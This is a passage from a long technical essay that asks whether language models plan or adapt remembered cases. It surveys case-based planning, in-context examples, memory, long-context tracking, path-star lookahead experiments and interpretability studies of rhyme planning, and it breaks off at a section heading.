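Kambhampati's other argument is about speed. A program that searches takes longer when it has more possibilities to examine. A language model takes constant time per token, so it answers an undecidable question, one that no procedure can settle in general, as fast as a trivial one. Kambhampati concludes in the slides that a problem's difficulty does not affect the model's ability to guess an answer.

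For models that answer immediately, the observation about speed is correct, since every pass runs the same layers. This rules out a search that expands to fit the problem, but the layers could still run a small search of fixed size. Constant speed also doesn't show that the layers are retrieving anything, since a network applying a learned rule would be just as fast. The conclusion about accuracy doesn't follow either, because a fixed amount of computation may be enough for an easy problem and too little for a hard one.

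### What reasoning models change

A reasoning model still takes roughly constant time per token, but the number of tokens it writes can vary, and its total time often rises with difficulty. Some researchers treat the length of the reasoning trace as a counterpart of human response time. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) illustrates the idea with Raven's problems, visual puzzles in which the solver completes a pattern. If a model writes more for harder puzzles, one could take that as a sign of effort that increases with difficulty. But the paper also warns that habits of style or formatting can shape a trace, and that it is easy to overstate how much the trace affects the answer.

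Longer traces for harder problems wouldn't settle the dispute, because case reuse also takes longer when the old solution needs more repair. CHEF took more steps with the broccoli than it would have taken with a vegetable that liquid doesn't spoil. Hard problems are often also unusual, so researchers need problems that are hard but familiar, or easy but unusual, to tell the two accounts apart.

Kambhampati's group tried something close to this in 2025. They trained small transformers on traces of A*, a standard search algorithm, solving mazes. Each trace lists the algorithm's steps, and the number of steps A* needs gives an exact measure of a maze's difficulty. On new kinds of maze, the length of the transformers' own traces matched that measure only loosely, though more closely for mazes similar to those in the training set. Even on grids with no walls, the transformers often wrote very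 long traces. The group concluded that trace length reflected approximate recall more than effort adjusted to the problem. This result counts against reading length as effort, though the models were small and imitated a fixed algorithm.

Reasoning models also weaken the claim that nothing in a model's training could teach it to reason. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) stresses that their training goes beyond next-word prediction and includes several stages meant to develop this ability. The paper rejects a sharp line between imitating reasoning and doing it. Kambhampati draws that line at verification, counting a shortcut as reasoning only if the reasoner can also establish that its answer is correct. A model that writes out a plan, tests each precondition correctly and fixes what fails would come close to meeting that standard for that plan, wherever the first draft came from.

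His group's position has shifted since the early papers. In late 2024 they treated o1 as a new kind of system, a "large reasoning model", and reported that it did much better on their planning tests. In 2025 they attributed such gains mainly to training in which a checker marks the model's solutions right or wrong. On this view, reinforcement learning gradually builds the checker's verdicts into the model's guesses, so its first attempts are more often correct. The group also argued that people shouldn't read reasoning traces as a record of thought. The position is still sceptical, but it gives a much larger role to training against a checker than "approximate retrieval" did, and it no longer depends on the model's memory of human writing.

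### Adapting a plan can be as hard as making one

Case-based planning has been a recognised branch of planning research since the CHEF system. *Case-based planning* (Cox, Muñoz-Avila and Bergmann, 2006) contrasts it with the usual approach of building a plan by search, but several of the systems it surveys use a search-based planner to adapt the retrieved case. A model could therefore retrieve a case and plan with it. Whether a model plans or only reuses cases depends on how much work remains after retrieval and how the model does that work.

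Adapting an old plan to a new problem can take a lot of work. In *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation*, Nebel and Koehler (1993) compared the worst-case computational difficulty of reusing a plan with that of making one from scratch, and found that reuse offers no provable gain in efficiency. The basic reason is that any planning problem can be paired with a trivial old problem whose solution is an empty plan. A method that could always adapt old plans quickly could turn that empty plan into a solution quickly, so it would be a fast method for planning in general.

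Nebel and Koehler also showed that reusing a plan can be strictly harder than planning from scratch if the planner has to be "conservative", which means keeping as much of the old plan as possible. Blocksworld helps show why. If any valid plan will do, the planner can put all the blocks on the table and start again. A conservative planner can't rely on this shortcut, and may have to compare many plans to find the one that keeps the most old steps.

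Some systems, such as Prodigy/Analogy, are not conservative. They replay old decisions, which Cox and colleagues note doesn't require keeping as much of the case as possible, so the stricter result doesn't apply. In the worst case, replay is as hard as planning from scratch, but Muñoz-Avila and Cox report that it was significantly faster on average in every experiment that they knew of. No theorem covers average cases, because nobody has a clear definition of an average planning problem.

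For language models, this means that "it only adapted a known plan" can be a complete explanation when the known plan is close to the new one, but is incomplete when the two are far apart. A model that regularly turned distant cases into valid plans would need a way to resolve conflicts between steps, and on hard problems that could take as much computation as planning without a case.

### Keeping the account testable

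The case-based account becomes unfalsifiable if its terms are too loose. If any text on a related subject counts as a case, and any change to it counts as adaptation, then every valid plan is an adapted case. Loose terms are tempting because the training data is so large and developers of the leading models don't publish a full list of it. A critic can always suppose that it included a close match. Supporters of search may be similarly tempted to describe any sensible first move as lookahead.

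Critics can avoid this by stating before a test which solved problems could have been available to the model, how they measure similarity, and which changes count as adaptation. They could reasonably limit adaptation to renaming objects and adding or dropping a few steps. If the model then solves a problem, and those changes could not have produced the solution from any available case, the case-based account fails for that problem.

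With such commitments, case reuse and search lead to different predictions.

| Change to the test | If the model reuses cases | If the model searches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Problems get further from known cases but need no more search | Accuracy falls | Accuracy stays about the same |
| Problems need more search but stay equally close to known cases | Accuracy changes little | Accuracy falls |
| The developer leaves one family of solved problems out of training | Accuracy falls mainly on that family | Accuracy changes little, if other problems teach the same skills |
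| Arbitrary names replace familiar ones | Accuracy falls, if names guide retrieval | Accuracy stays about the same |
| A new rule makes the familiar solution illegal | Errors repeat steps of the old solution | Errors come from mispredicted states or unfinished branches |
| The model may write as much as it likes | Length follows the amount of repair | Length follows the number of states to examine |

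Together, the first two predictions are the most informative because they separate the effects of familiarity and difficulty. The prediction about names is a weaker test. A case library indexed by structure would still return the right case after the names changed, so a model that copes with obfuscation might be retrieving by structure. And a model that searches by writing out states could lose accuracy under strange names because it makes more mistakes copying them.

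The kind of error a model makes may reveal more than its score. In the version of the three-block problem where the table has room for only two blocks, a model that puts C on the table anyway makes the mistake that case reuse predicts. A model that tries the legal moves but writes down a wrong state makes a different mistake, though both plans score zero.

Evidence against case reuse also isn't automatically evidence for search. A model that has learned the rule of clearing everything onto the table would do well on unfamiliar Blocksworld problems and on ones with huge numbers of possible states, so it would pass the tests of distance and search size without retrieving a case or looking ahead. It would do badly only on problems where the rule stops working, such as those with limited table space.

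## What longer inputs add: worked examples, rules and records

A developer can fill a long input with solved problems, a full statement of the rules, or a record of the current state and earlier attempts. Solved problems mainly help a model reuse past cases, while rules and records can help it either reuse cases or search.

| Text in the input | What case reuse can do with it | What search can do with it |
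| --- | --- | --- |
| Solved examples | Copy and adapt their plans | Take hints about which moves tend to work |
| Statement of the rules | Find the steps of an old plan that need repair | Predict the state after each possible action |
| Record of the state and earlier attempts | See where the problem differs from the old one, and treat failures as cases | Start from the right state and skip branches that have already failed |

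A solved example usually contains only a problem and its finished plan. It leaves out the dead ends and the reasons for each step, which Prodigy/Analogy stored, so the easiest way to use it is to follow the plan. Examples can also teach a general rule. From a dozen of them, a model might work out that it can clear every block onto the table, or it might learn only the required format.

### How a model copies from its input

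Transformers draw on earlier text through attention. Each layer contains several attention heads, and each head gives every token a query, a key and a value, all of them lists of numbers. The head compares the query of the current token, i, with the key of each token j up to that point, and gives token j the weight

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

where d is the length of a key and the sum runs over the same tokens. It then adds up the values in proportion to these weights. The weights sum to 1, so a token can gain weight only if others lose it. The comparisons also become expensive. By the estimate in Understanding AI's *Why large language models struggle with long contexts*, a prompt ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many attention operations.

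Suppose the input contains the earlier problem with red, blue and green blocks, and the model has started its new plan with "Unstack C from A". Some attention heads, called induction heads, can match this step to "Unstack red from blue" and copy the step that followed, "Put down red". Other heads can match C to red because each sits on another block at the start, and the model then writes "Put down C". This is the simplest form of case reuse, but the same mechanism can also fetch a precondition from the rules or the latest position of a block. We therefore can't tell whether a model is reusing a case just from its attention to earlier text.

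An early experiment shows how strongly an example can influence a model's output. In *Translating Natural Language to Planning Goals with Large-Language Models* (2023), a model had to turn English requests for equal stacks of blocks into formal goals. With eight blocks, its one example had four stacks, and the test requests asked for either two or four. The model copied the example's pattern in 90–95% of cases and was right 51% of the time, about as often as if it had always copied.

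### More examples

In 2024, Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues reported that very long lists of examples helped models on a wide range of tasks. Bohnet, Nova and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to planning in *Exploring and Benchmarking Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models*. The models had to write a plan without checking each step. On Blocksworld problems with three to seven blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 35% with one example and 48% with 40, but more examples didn't help. GPT-4 Turbo started near zero and peaked at 43% with 200 examples. On Mini-Grid, in which a robot finds its way through rooms with locked doors, Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 77% with 400 examples.

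On problems with eight or nine blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 36.3% when its 70 examples had three to seven blocks, but only 18.4% when the examples were as large as the test problems. If the model had mainly been copying plans from its examples, the larger ones should have helped more. The smaller examples may have shown the method more clearly, or the larger ones may have hurt performance by making the prompt longer.

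These success rates are now out of date. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash, without any planning software, averaged about 97% on four sets of problems from PlanBench, a benchmark from Kambhampati's group. Extra examples don't help on every task. In *M³P-R1* (2026), which tested models on planning robot movements, going from one example to four brought small or inconsistent gains, even for GPT-5.2.

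### The closest examples

If models reuse cases, it should matter which cases they get. *Improving Large Language Model Planning with Action Sequence Similarity* (Zhao, Sedghi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a library of 28,000 solved Blocksworld problems. At about 400 tokens each, only about 2,500 would fit in a million-token window, so someone has to choose which ones to include.

Zhao and colleagues measured how similar two plans are by their longest shared run of consecutive actions, ignoring which blocks the actions involve. If the plans have m and n actions and the shared run has r, the similarity is r²/(mn). For example, plans of six and eight actions that share a run of four have a similarity of 16/48, or one third. A new problem has no plan to compare, so Zhao and colleagues first had Gemini 1.5 Pro draft one using random examples. They then gave it the stored problems whose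 plans were most like the draft and asked for a plan again. For comparison, they chose examples by the wording of the problem, and by similarity to a known correct plan.

| Percentage of problems solved, by number of examples | 1 | 4 | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| **3–7 blocks** | | | | | |
| Random examples | 36 | 39 | 43 | 37 | 35 |
| Similar wording | 25 | 36 | 40 | 41 | 36 |
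| Plans similar to the model's draft | 51 | 58 | 55 | 49 | 49 |
| Plans similar to a correct plan | 43 | 57 | 61 | 67 | 66 |
| **8–20 blocks, with examples of 3–7 blocks** | | | | | |
| Random examples | 8 | 16 | 14 | 11 | 8 |
| Plans similar to the model's draft | 25 | 35 | 36 | 40 | 38 |
| Plans similar to a correct plan | 11 | 18 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Four well-chosen examples worked much better than a hundred random ones. A single example worded like the problem worked worse than a random one, because problems that look alike can need very different plans. In one case, Gemini tried to stack a block on another that had two blocks on top of it. On a puzzle based on Tetris, the model never scored above 6% with random examples but reached 47% with examples whose plans were close to a correct one.

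This is some of the best evidence that the models of 2024 adapted plans from their input. Examples chosen with the help of a correct plan give away part of the answer, so the gains from them show that the model could use a nearly finished solution. Copying explains the successes on larger problems less well, because a problem with 20 blocks usually needs a much longer plan than any in the library. The model had to join pieces of several plans or apply a method it had picked up from them, and it failed on most of these problems.

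### Libraries that grow

Software around a language model can store new cases, the missing last step of the case-based reasoning cycle. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) calls this case-based memory when the software keeps past episodes nearly unchanged and reuses them as examples. *Memento* (2025) takes its design directly from case-based reasoning. Its case bank stores situations, actions and rewards, and training improves the rule for choosing a case without changing the language model.

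Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian (2025), in *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, started with a few human-written examples and added a record of each of the model's successful runs. At each decision, the software retrieved the most relevant stretches of past runs. Success on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based world, rose from 73% to 89%, a bigger gain than from replacing GPT-4o mini with the larger GPT-4o. Some successful runs made poor examples because they contained bad decisions that happened to do no harm.

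Bad lessons are a problem for newer systems too. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash on eight sets of tasks. It averaged 79.5 without a memory, and three older memory methods raised that only to between 80.3 and 81.7. They then looked at 355 failures on tasks the model had always solved without a memory, and traced 52% of them to an item from memory that the model had followed, often a wrong one. In one example, the model followed a stored rule that a task was complete once an object stood beside a lit lamp, although the run the rule came from showed this was false.

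Their own system keeps short lessons but links each one to the run it came from, so the model can check it. It averaged 90.2, compared with 87.0 for the same lessons without the links. The lessons alone gave most of the gain, so much of what helped was general advice rather than cases to copy.

### Rules and failed attempts

Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, put examples, rules and a record of failures into one prompt. They gave Gemini 1.5 Pro, their main model, the rules of Blocksworld in PDDL and 16 solved problems. After it wrote a plan, they asked it to check the preconditions of each action in turn and write down the resulting state. If it found an error, they added the plan and the critique to the prompt and asked for another plan, up to ten times.

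On problems with three to five blocks, accuracy rose from 49.8% to 89.3% when the model checked each plan five times and took a majority vote. It reached 91.5% when an exact program checked the plans instead. Adding examples helped much less, and accuracy levelled off at about eight examples. Self-checking had made earlier models perform worse in the studies Kambhampati cites, so the instructions for checking seem to matter a great deal.

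Bohnet and colleagues tested this on 1,000 problems with three to seven blocks by removing parts of the checking prompt. About 56% of first plans were correct.

| Checking prompt | Correct after ten rounds |
| --- | ---: |
| Rules and step-by-step instructions | 79.5% |
| No rules | 74.4% |
| No rules, and no instruction to look up preconditions and write down states | 64.0% |
| Only a general request to verify the plan | 57.5% |

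Most of the gain therefore depended on working out the states, which is part of planning in the strict sense. The rules may have mattered less because Blocksworld is familiar and the prompt for writing plans still included them. General instructions can also be hard to apply. In *LLMs with in-context learning for Algorithmic Theoretical Physics* (2026), a small study of nine problems, a model did best with three examples tailored to the task and worst with an abstract description of the method.

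The record of failures supports repair at least as much as search. In one printed example, the model tried to pick up a block that had another on top of it. Its second plan added a step to remove the upper block, but by then a third block was on top of that one. The next plan reached the goal after six actions but continued with an illegal one. The model replaced that action with a legal one, which lifted a block and put it straight back. CHEF repaired its recipes in a similar way but diagnosed its failures better.

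### What gets lost in a long input

A long record helps only if the model can still use it. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on inputs of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. The tasks required recalling a stated fact, tracking a state through many changes, such as the positions of balls under cups, or learning a pattern from many observations. Recall held up fairly well, but performance on the other two kinds of task fell by up to 80% between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens. At 512,000 tokens, leading models of mid-2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, were often no better than simple baselines at tracking balls, piles of coins or market orders.

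For planning, tracking matters more than recall, because the current state may not appear in the record and the model has to compute it from the actions. But the test was severe. Yen and colleagues told models not to use code and gave reasoning models only 16,000 extra tokens. If a swap takes 20 tokens to describe, an input of 512,000 tokens contains about 25,000 swaps, far too many for a model to write out the new order after each one. Many reasoning models ran out of tokens. The results therefore show how models perform when they can't keep a written state up to date, which a planner with a large output window often can.

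Checking a plan also differs from finding a fact, because every step has to be legal. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, Jain and Velingker (2026) asked models to find short runs of words that met certain conditions in inputs of about 128,000 tokens or more. Most models became much less accurate when asked for all such runs instead of any one, even though there was still only one to find. Claude Opus 4.6 improved. Runs with one pair of words out of order also misled the models, and these near misses resemble a plan with one illegal step.

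Length itself may not be the main cause of errors on long inputs. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) tested five small open models on looking up a value in a text. On four of them, irrelevant filler hardly reduced accuracy, but adding one statement giving a competing value multiplied the loss by 9 to 110. The share of attention on the correct statement explained 35–58% of the variation in loss, while length explained 2–8%.

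A plan's record contains many conflicting values for the same facts. After six steps of the three-block problem, one line may put A on the table and another may put A on B, with only the second still true. If larger models behave in the same way, deleting outdated states should help more than shortening the record in general, although some planning systems do keep the whole context short. *General Decision Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 made least use of evidence in the middle of an input, even at 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, so the current state probably belongs near the end.

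### False first steps

A model's own accumulating text may also change how it plans. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, propose that models plan whole continuations but often start with a poor one. If I is the text so far, s a possible continuation and φ the type of task, they suppose that

P(s | I, φ) ∝ P(I | s, φ) × P(s | φ)

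The last factor is the model's prior, its general expectation for such tasks. The factor before it measures how well a continuation fits the text so far. Text by people differs from what the model would write, so at first many continuations seem to fit and the prior has a large influence. As the model's own text accumulates, the fit becomes clearer and the prior matters less. The plan should therefore shift early and then settle, and early output is likely to be biased by the prior.

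To test for settling, Yan and colleagues had two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, write sequences of 60 guesses of people's heights. They ran each model 69 times with different starting values and used its internal activations to predict the numbers it would write later. Predictions were much less accurate for numbers further ahead. But predictions of the third number ahead improved as the sequence grew, eventually explaining nearly 80% of the variance for Llama and almost all of it for Qwen. That fits the theory, but the models always chose the most probable token, which often leads to repetitive text, and a repeating sequence would be easy to predict even if the model had no plan.

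In the test of bias, the models were given 64 random numbers from a bell curve and had to add 64 more. They then continued again from only their own 64 numbers. When the true mean was 10, Llama's first number averaged −1.9 after the real samples and 9.4 after its own numbers. Over a whole list, the models' numbers drifted back towards the true mean.

The benefit of self-written text was less consistent than this example suggests. Across seven means, Llama's first number moved significantly closer to the truth in three cases and significantly further away in two. None of the differences for Qwen was significant. Yan and colleagues note that they haven't tested ordinary prose. Neither experiment involved choosing actions to reach a goal.

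If the effect does extend to plans, it would do more harm there, because a bad first action changes the state that every later action starts from, while a biased first number doesn't stop later ones from being right. A model that drafts a plan before committing to it could correct a bad first action if it goes back to that step instead of just continuing from it.

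## Lookahead inside the model before it writes

A model would do better to choose the right first action than to correct a bad one later. Before it has written anything, any lookahead has to happen in its activations, the numbers that its layers compute from the text so far. Researchers call this latent planning. If a model could look many steps ahead this way, it would hardly need a long output window to plan. Otherwise, it has to work out the steps in writing or get its plan from memory.

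### Why next-token prediction leaves room for lookahead

A language model scores one token at a time, which makes it look short-sighted. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, proved that these scores can nevertheless take account of everything that might follow. They compared ordinary language models with energy-based models, which give a single score to a whole reply. If R(y) is the score of reply y, an energy-based model gives it the probability

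P(y) = exp(R(y)) / Σ exp(R(y′))

where the sum runs over all possible replies y′. Such a model looks ahead by definition, because the score depends on how the reply ends. It is also impractical. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ replies of ten tokens, and the sum includes every one of them.

Blondel and colleagues showed that each energy-based model has an exact next-token counterpart. Suppose that the score of a reply is the sum of a reward r for each of its tokens. If only the finished reply earns a reward, the last token gets all of it. The counterpart then gives token y, coming after text s, the score

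q(s, y) = r(s, y) + log Σ exp(q(s + y, y′))

where s + y is the text with the new token added, and the sum runs over every token y′ that could come next. A token that ends the reply scores only its own reward. Each q on the right contains a sum of the same kind, so the score of a token takes in every possible continuation up to the end of the reply. Researchers in reinforcement learning know this relation as the soft Bellman equation.

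Suppose a reply has two tokens, and the first is either A or B. Neither earns anything itself. The endings that can follow A are worth 2 and 0, and both endings that can follow B are worth 1. Then

q(A) = log(e² + e⁰) ≈ 2.13

q(B) = log(e¹ + e¹) ≈ 1.69

P(A) = exp(q(A)) / (exp(q(A)) + exp(q(B))) ≈ 0.61

A and B have equal immediate rewards, and their endings have the same average reward, so the preference for A comes from the better of A's two endings. Scoring the four complete replies directly gives the same result. The two that start with A have probabilities of about 0.53 and 0.07, and their sum is about 0.61 when added before rounding.

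The stored distances to the goal in the three-block problem served a similar purpose, but they counted only the best continuation of each move, whereas the sum in Blondel and colleagues' formula counts all of them. If B had five endings worth 1, it would score about 2.61 and the model would be more likely to choose B than A, even though the best reply still starts with A. Making all the rewards ten times larger would make A the more likely choice again.

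The proof shows that stored lookahead is possible, since a network that had learned these scores would not need to search. The proof treats q as a table with a separate entry for every possible text, but a real network has to approximate that table. Blondel and colleagues acknowledge that this is very difficult, since the network must estimate the value of all possible futures from the earlier text alone.

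Calculating the scores from the rewards would take as long as the impossible sum over all replies, but training on examples avoids that calculation. Blondel and colleagues proved that if next-token training reaches its lowest possible loss, the result matches the best energy-based model for the same data. They confirmed this with models small enough to compute exactly. They also proved a weaker guarantee for networks that don't reach that loss. If every score is within ε of its correct value, the divergence between the two models, a standard measure of how much their probabilities differ, is at most 2Tε for replies of up to T tokens. With errors of 0.01 and replies of 1,000 tokens, that limit is 20, which is too loose to guarantee much.

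The result also helps explain what reinforcement learning can do. Developers usually reward good replies and penalise the model for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. The ideal solution is an energy-based model, so this training pushes a next-token model towards scores that include the value of what comes later. Experiments are needed to show how close a particular model gets.

### A task where training misses the first step

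Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, had already found a simple task that models learn poorly with ordinary training. A path-star graph has a start node in the centre and several arms of equal length. The model gets a shuffled list of the connections, the start, and a goal at the end of one arm, and it has to write the path from start to goal. Suppose one arm runs 5 → 7 → 3 → 9, the other runs 5 → 4 → 8 → 2, and the goal is 2. The correct answer is 5, 4, 8, 2. The only decision is between 7 and 4, and nothing near the start shows which is right. A solver has to follow each arm to its end or, more easily, trace the path back from 2 to 8 to 4.

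Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer, a pretrained GPT-2 Large and a Mamba network, which has a different design. They trained each one on up to 200,000 graphs of one shape until it reproduced all the training answers. On new graphs of the same shape with d arms, the networks were right about 1/d of the time, no better than picking an arm at random. For the networks that took less compute to train, training for as many as 500 passes through the data made no difference.

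The cause is teacher forcing, which means giving a network all the correct earlier tokens when it learns to predict the next one. Once it has 5 and 4, it can find 8 by looking up the connection that starts at 4, and it can find 2 the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's unintended cues. The network learns the lookup quickly, and after that, it can learn to look ahead only from the choice between 7 and 4.

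That choice gives very little guidance. Tracing an arm back takes several correct operations in a row, and a mistake in any of them makes the answer more or less random. If the network had ten possible operations at each of five steps, there would be 100,000 combinations, and training would give no credit for one that was nearly right.

Several tests supported this explanation. When Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied a random first node, the trained networks almost always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. Replacing the earlier answer tokens with meaningless ones during training made the lookup impossible. Most networks then failed to learn even the training examples, but on some easier graphs they also solved new problems. Reversing the answer, so that the network wrote 2, 8, 4, 5, worked much better, and even networks trained from scratch could solve the task.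 The networks could trace the path, but training in the usual order didn't lead them to do it internally.

This differs from the common argument that small errors add up. A model that gets each token wrong 1% of the time has about an 87% chance of making at least one error in 200 tokens. It may still have a good plan that it carries out badly, and a program that checks each step could correct the errors. On path-star graphs, the model goes wrong at the first decision, before errors can add up.

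Blondel and colleagues' proof is consistent with these results because it describes the best possible outcome of training, which the networks didn't reach. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) also attributes the failure to optimisation, and notes that it persists even with enough data. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund, 2024) found that changing how the problem is presented can make it learnable with teacher forcing. Training on the same graph with several goals helped, since the network then had to connect its first step with the goal.

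### Training methods that address the shortcut

Most later methods make the network predict more than the next token. In multi-token prediction, it predicts several upcoming tokens from the same point, so its activations at the start node have to carry information about nodes further along the path. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) confirmed that ordinary training fails on path-star graphs and found that multi-token prediction succeeds. It then tested both on a binary tree, where the correct path keeps branching and the shortcut of looking up the next connection isn't enough. Ordinary training began to work there, but multi-token prediction still did better, so the shortcut explains only part of the difference.

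*Multi-Token Prediction Needs Registers* (2025) adds special tokens to the training text, which the network uses to predict text further ahead. A GPT-2 Large model finetuned this way solved path-star graphs of several shapes. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) instead trains a model to rank tokens by how soon they will appear. This was the only one of six training methods to reach perfect accuracy on graphs with five arms of length five. Predicting four tokens at once failed on those graphs, so it matters how far ahead the extra predictions reach.

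*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trains a network to predict its own next internal state. The network performed strongly on path-star graphs after 200,000 examples. The paper also reports that several multi-token methods made next-token prediction worse, which is a serious drawback for a general language model. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) keeps ordinary training but changes the text by inserting a later part of the path, as a subgoal, before the first decision.

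In *Thinking into the Future*, by Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026), the model feeds its final activations back in as extra input several times before writing certain tokens. Training pushes each of these inputs towards one of the tokens that should come next. The model solved 35.5% of full-size Sudokus, compared with 12.5% after ordinary training. A version with blank extra tokens also solved 12.5%, so extra computation without a lookahead target didn't help. The gain in mazes was much smaller, from 18.5% to 21.5%.

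These results show that transformers can learn internal lookahead, and that the training signal largely determines whether they do. But most of the results come from small networks trained for one task, so they provide little evidence about what a general language model has learned.

### How many steps fit into one forward pass

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, measured how deep this lookahead goes. They asked models only for the first node on the correct arm, so the lookup shortcut couldn't help, and they allowed no written reasoning. They trained a separate model for each arm length and counted a model as successful if it clearly beat guessing for at least one number of arms between two and ten.

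| Model | Training | Greatest depth learned, in steps |
| --- | --- | ---: |
| Transformer with 1.6 million parameters | From scratch | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Finetuned | 3 |
| Qwen3-32B | Finetuned | 5 |
| GPT-4o | Finetuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | None for this task; solved examples in the prompt | 7 |

Larger models coped much better with additional arms but only slightly better with longer ones. The failures were also abrupt, as when GPT-4o learned five-step problems but never did better than guessing when trained directly on six-step ones. Some models trained on shorter arms could trace up to eight steps in tests, so they could carry out a longer version of the method than they could discover by training on longer problems. Xu and colleagues point to earlier work in which small transformers handled at least 15 steps after training on a mixture of shallow and deep problems. GPT-5.4's seven steps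 are a lower limit because Xu and colleagues couldn't finetune it.

The mistakes suggest that the models traced the path back from the goal. On arms longer than those in its training, 95% of Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers were nodes on the correct arm but too far along it, as expected if the model ran out of steps while tracing back. In the small transformer, attention also concentrated on the connections between the goal and the start when there were three or more arms.

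This is good evidence of lookahead that isn't case reuse, because the connections change from graph to graph and a remembered path would usually be wrong. But there is only one way back from the goal, so a model can trace it without comparing alternatives, and the result isn't evidence of a search with many branches. A planning problem with several routes at each step would need more work for the same depth.

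### Why reading a future word isn't enough

Researchers can't control the number of steps as exactly in ordinary text, so they look for signs of later words in the activations. They often use a probe, a small classifier trained to read a particular piece of information. Dong, Zhou and colleagues, in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, trained probes on activations from the prompt, before the model had written anything. The probes could predict how long the reply would be, which character would appear in a story, and which option the model would choose at the end of a multiple-choice answer. The researchers describe this as planning.

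Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, think that this uses the word too broadly. A probe could predict many future tokens of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, but continuing that series takes no plan. A probe may also find information that the network never uses. They propose two conditions for latent planning:

1. **Forward planning.** A representation of a later word or idea causes the model to produce it more than one token ahead.
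2. **Backward planning.** The same representation causes the model to choose earlier words that prepare for it.

Their example of the difference is "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may represent Austin as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later, which would meet the first condition. But the second condition fails because the model would probably have written "is" anyway. Even a model that meets both conditions may not be planning in the strict sense, because they don't require it to compare different courses of action.

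Probes show that information about upcoming tokens usually fades quickly with distance. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families on general text. Its probes became less accurate the further ahead they predicted, and at eight tokens they did no better than guesses based on word frequency. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) found a similar pattern in written reasoning. Beyond the next two tokens, a probe's top five guesses no longer included the correct token more than half the time. The range was longer on tasks with a regular pattern, but as in the counting example, good predictions on those tasks don't require a plan.

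### Choosing "a" or "an"

Hanna and Ameisen's simplest test uses sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The likely ending is "an accountant", and the model has to choose the article before it writes the noun. They tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. When "an" was correct, the 14-billion-parameter model chose it more than 80% of the time. The two smallest models always wrote "a", and the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models fell in between.

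To find out why, Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders, extra networks that separate a model's activations into features, many of which respond to a recognisable idea. Features for "accountant" were already active before the model wrote the article. Switching these features off made "an" less likely. When the model had chosen the wrong article, making them five times stronger made "an" much more likely, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Neither change had much effect when the correct article was "a", which the models tend to write anyway.

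The "accountant" feature affects "an" mostly through intermediate features rather than a direct link, since the effect became much weaker when Hanna and Ameisen held the model's other features fixed. As evidence that the model doesn't just treat "an accountant" as one long word, they point to a test that begins "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the model has to choose "is" before writing "1". The larger models planned here as well. Smaller ones could work out the number but still wrote phrases such as "there are 1 dog". The results for Spanish articles were weaker.

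These experiments meet both conditions, but the planned word comes immediately after the word it affects. They refute the claim that a next-token model never takes a later word into account. Choosing the first of six actions because of the last would require looking much further ahead.

### Planning a rhyme

Rhyming couplets can show lookahead over a longer range, because a writer can choose the last word of the second line before starting it. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported the best-known case in 2025. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes how Lindsey's team gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second.

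When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed those features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The construction of the line changed along with its ending, so the planned word had also influenced the words before it. When they inserted a feature for an unrelated word, such as "green", the model ended the line with that word. This is the clearest case of planning a phrase in a language model, since one intervention meets both conditions. But Maar and colleagues point out that the evidence consists of a few examples from a single model, and outsiders can't repeat the experiment because the model isn't open.

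Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the same line to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller open model, which answered with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". They looked for features that pointed to a later word. Suppressing those features also had to remove that word, change the next token, and change something in between. No features met all of these conditions. The features for "habit" mattered only when Gemma was about to write the word, so it had improvised a valid rhyme.

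#### A disagreement about smaller models

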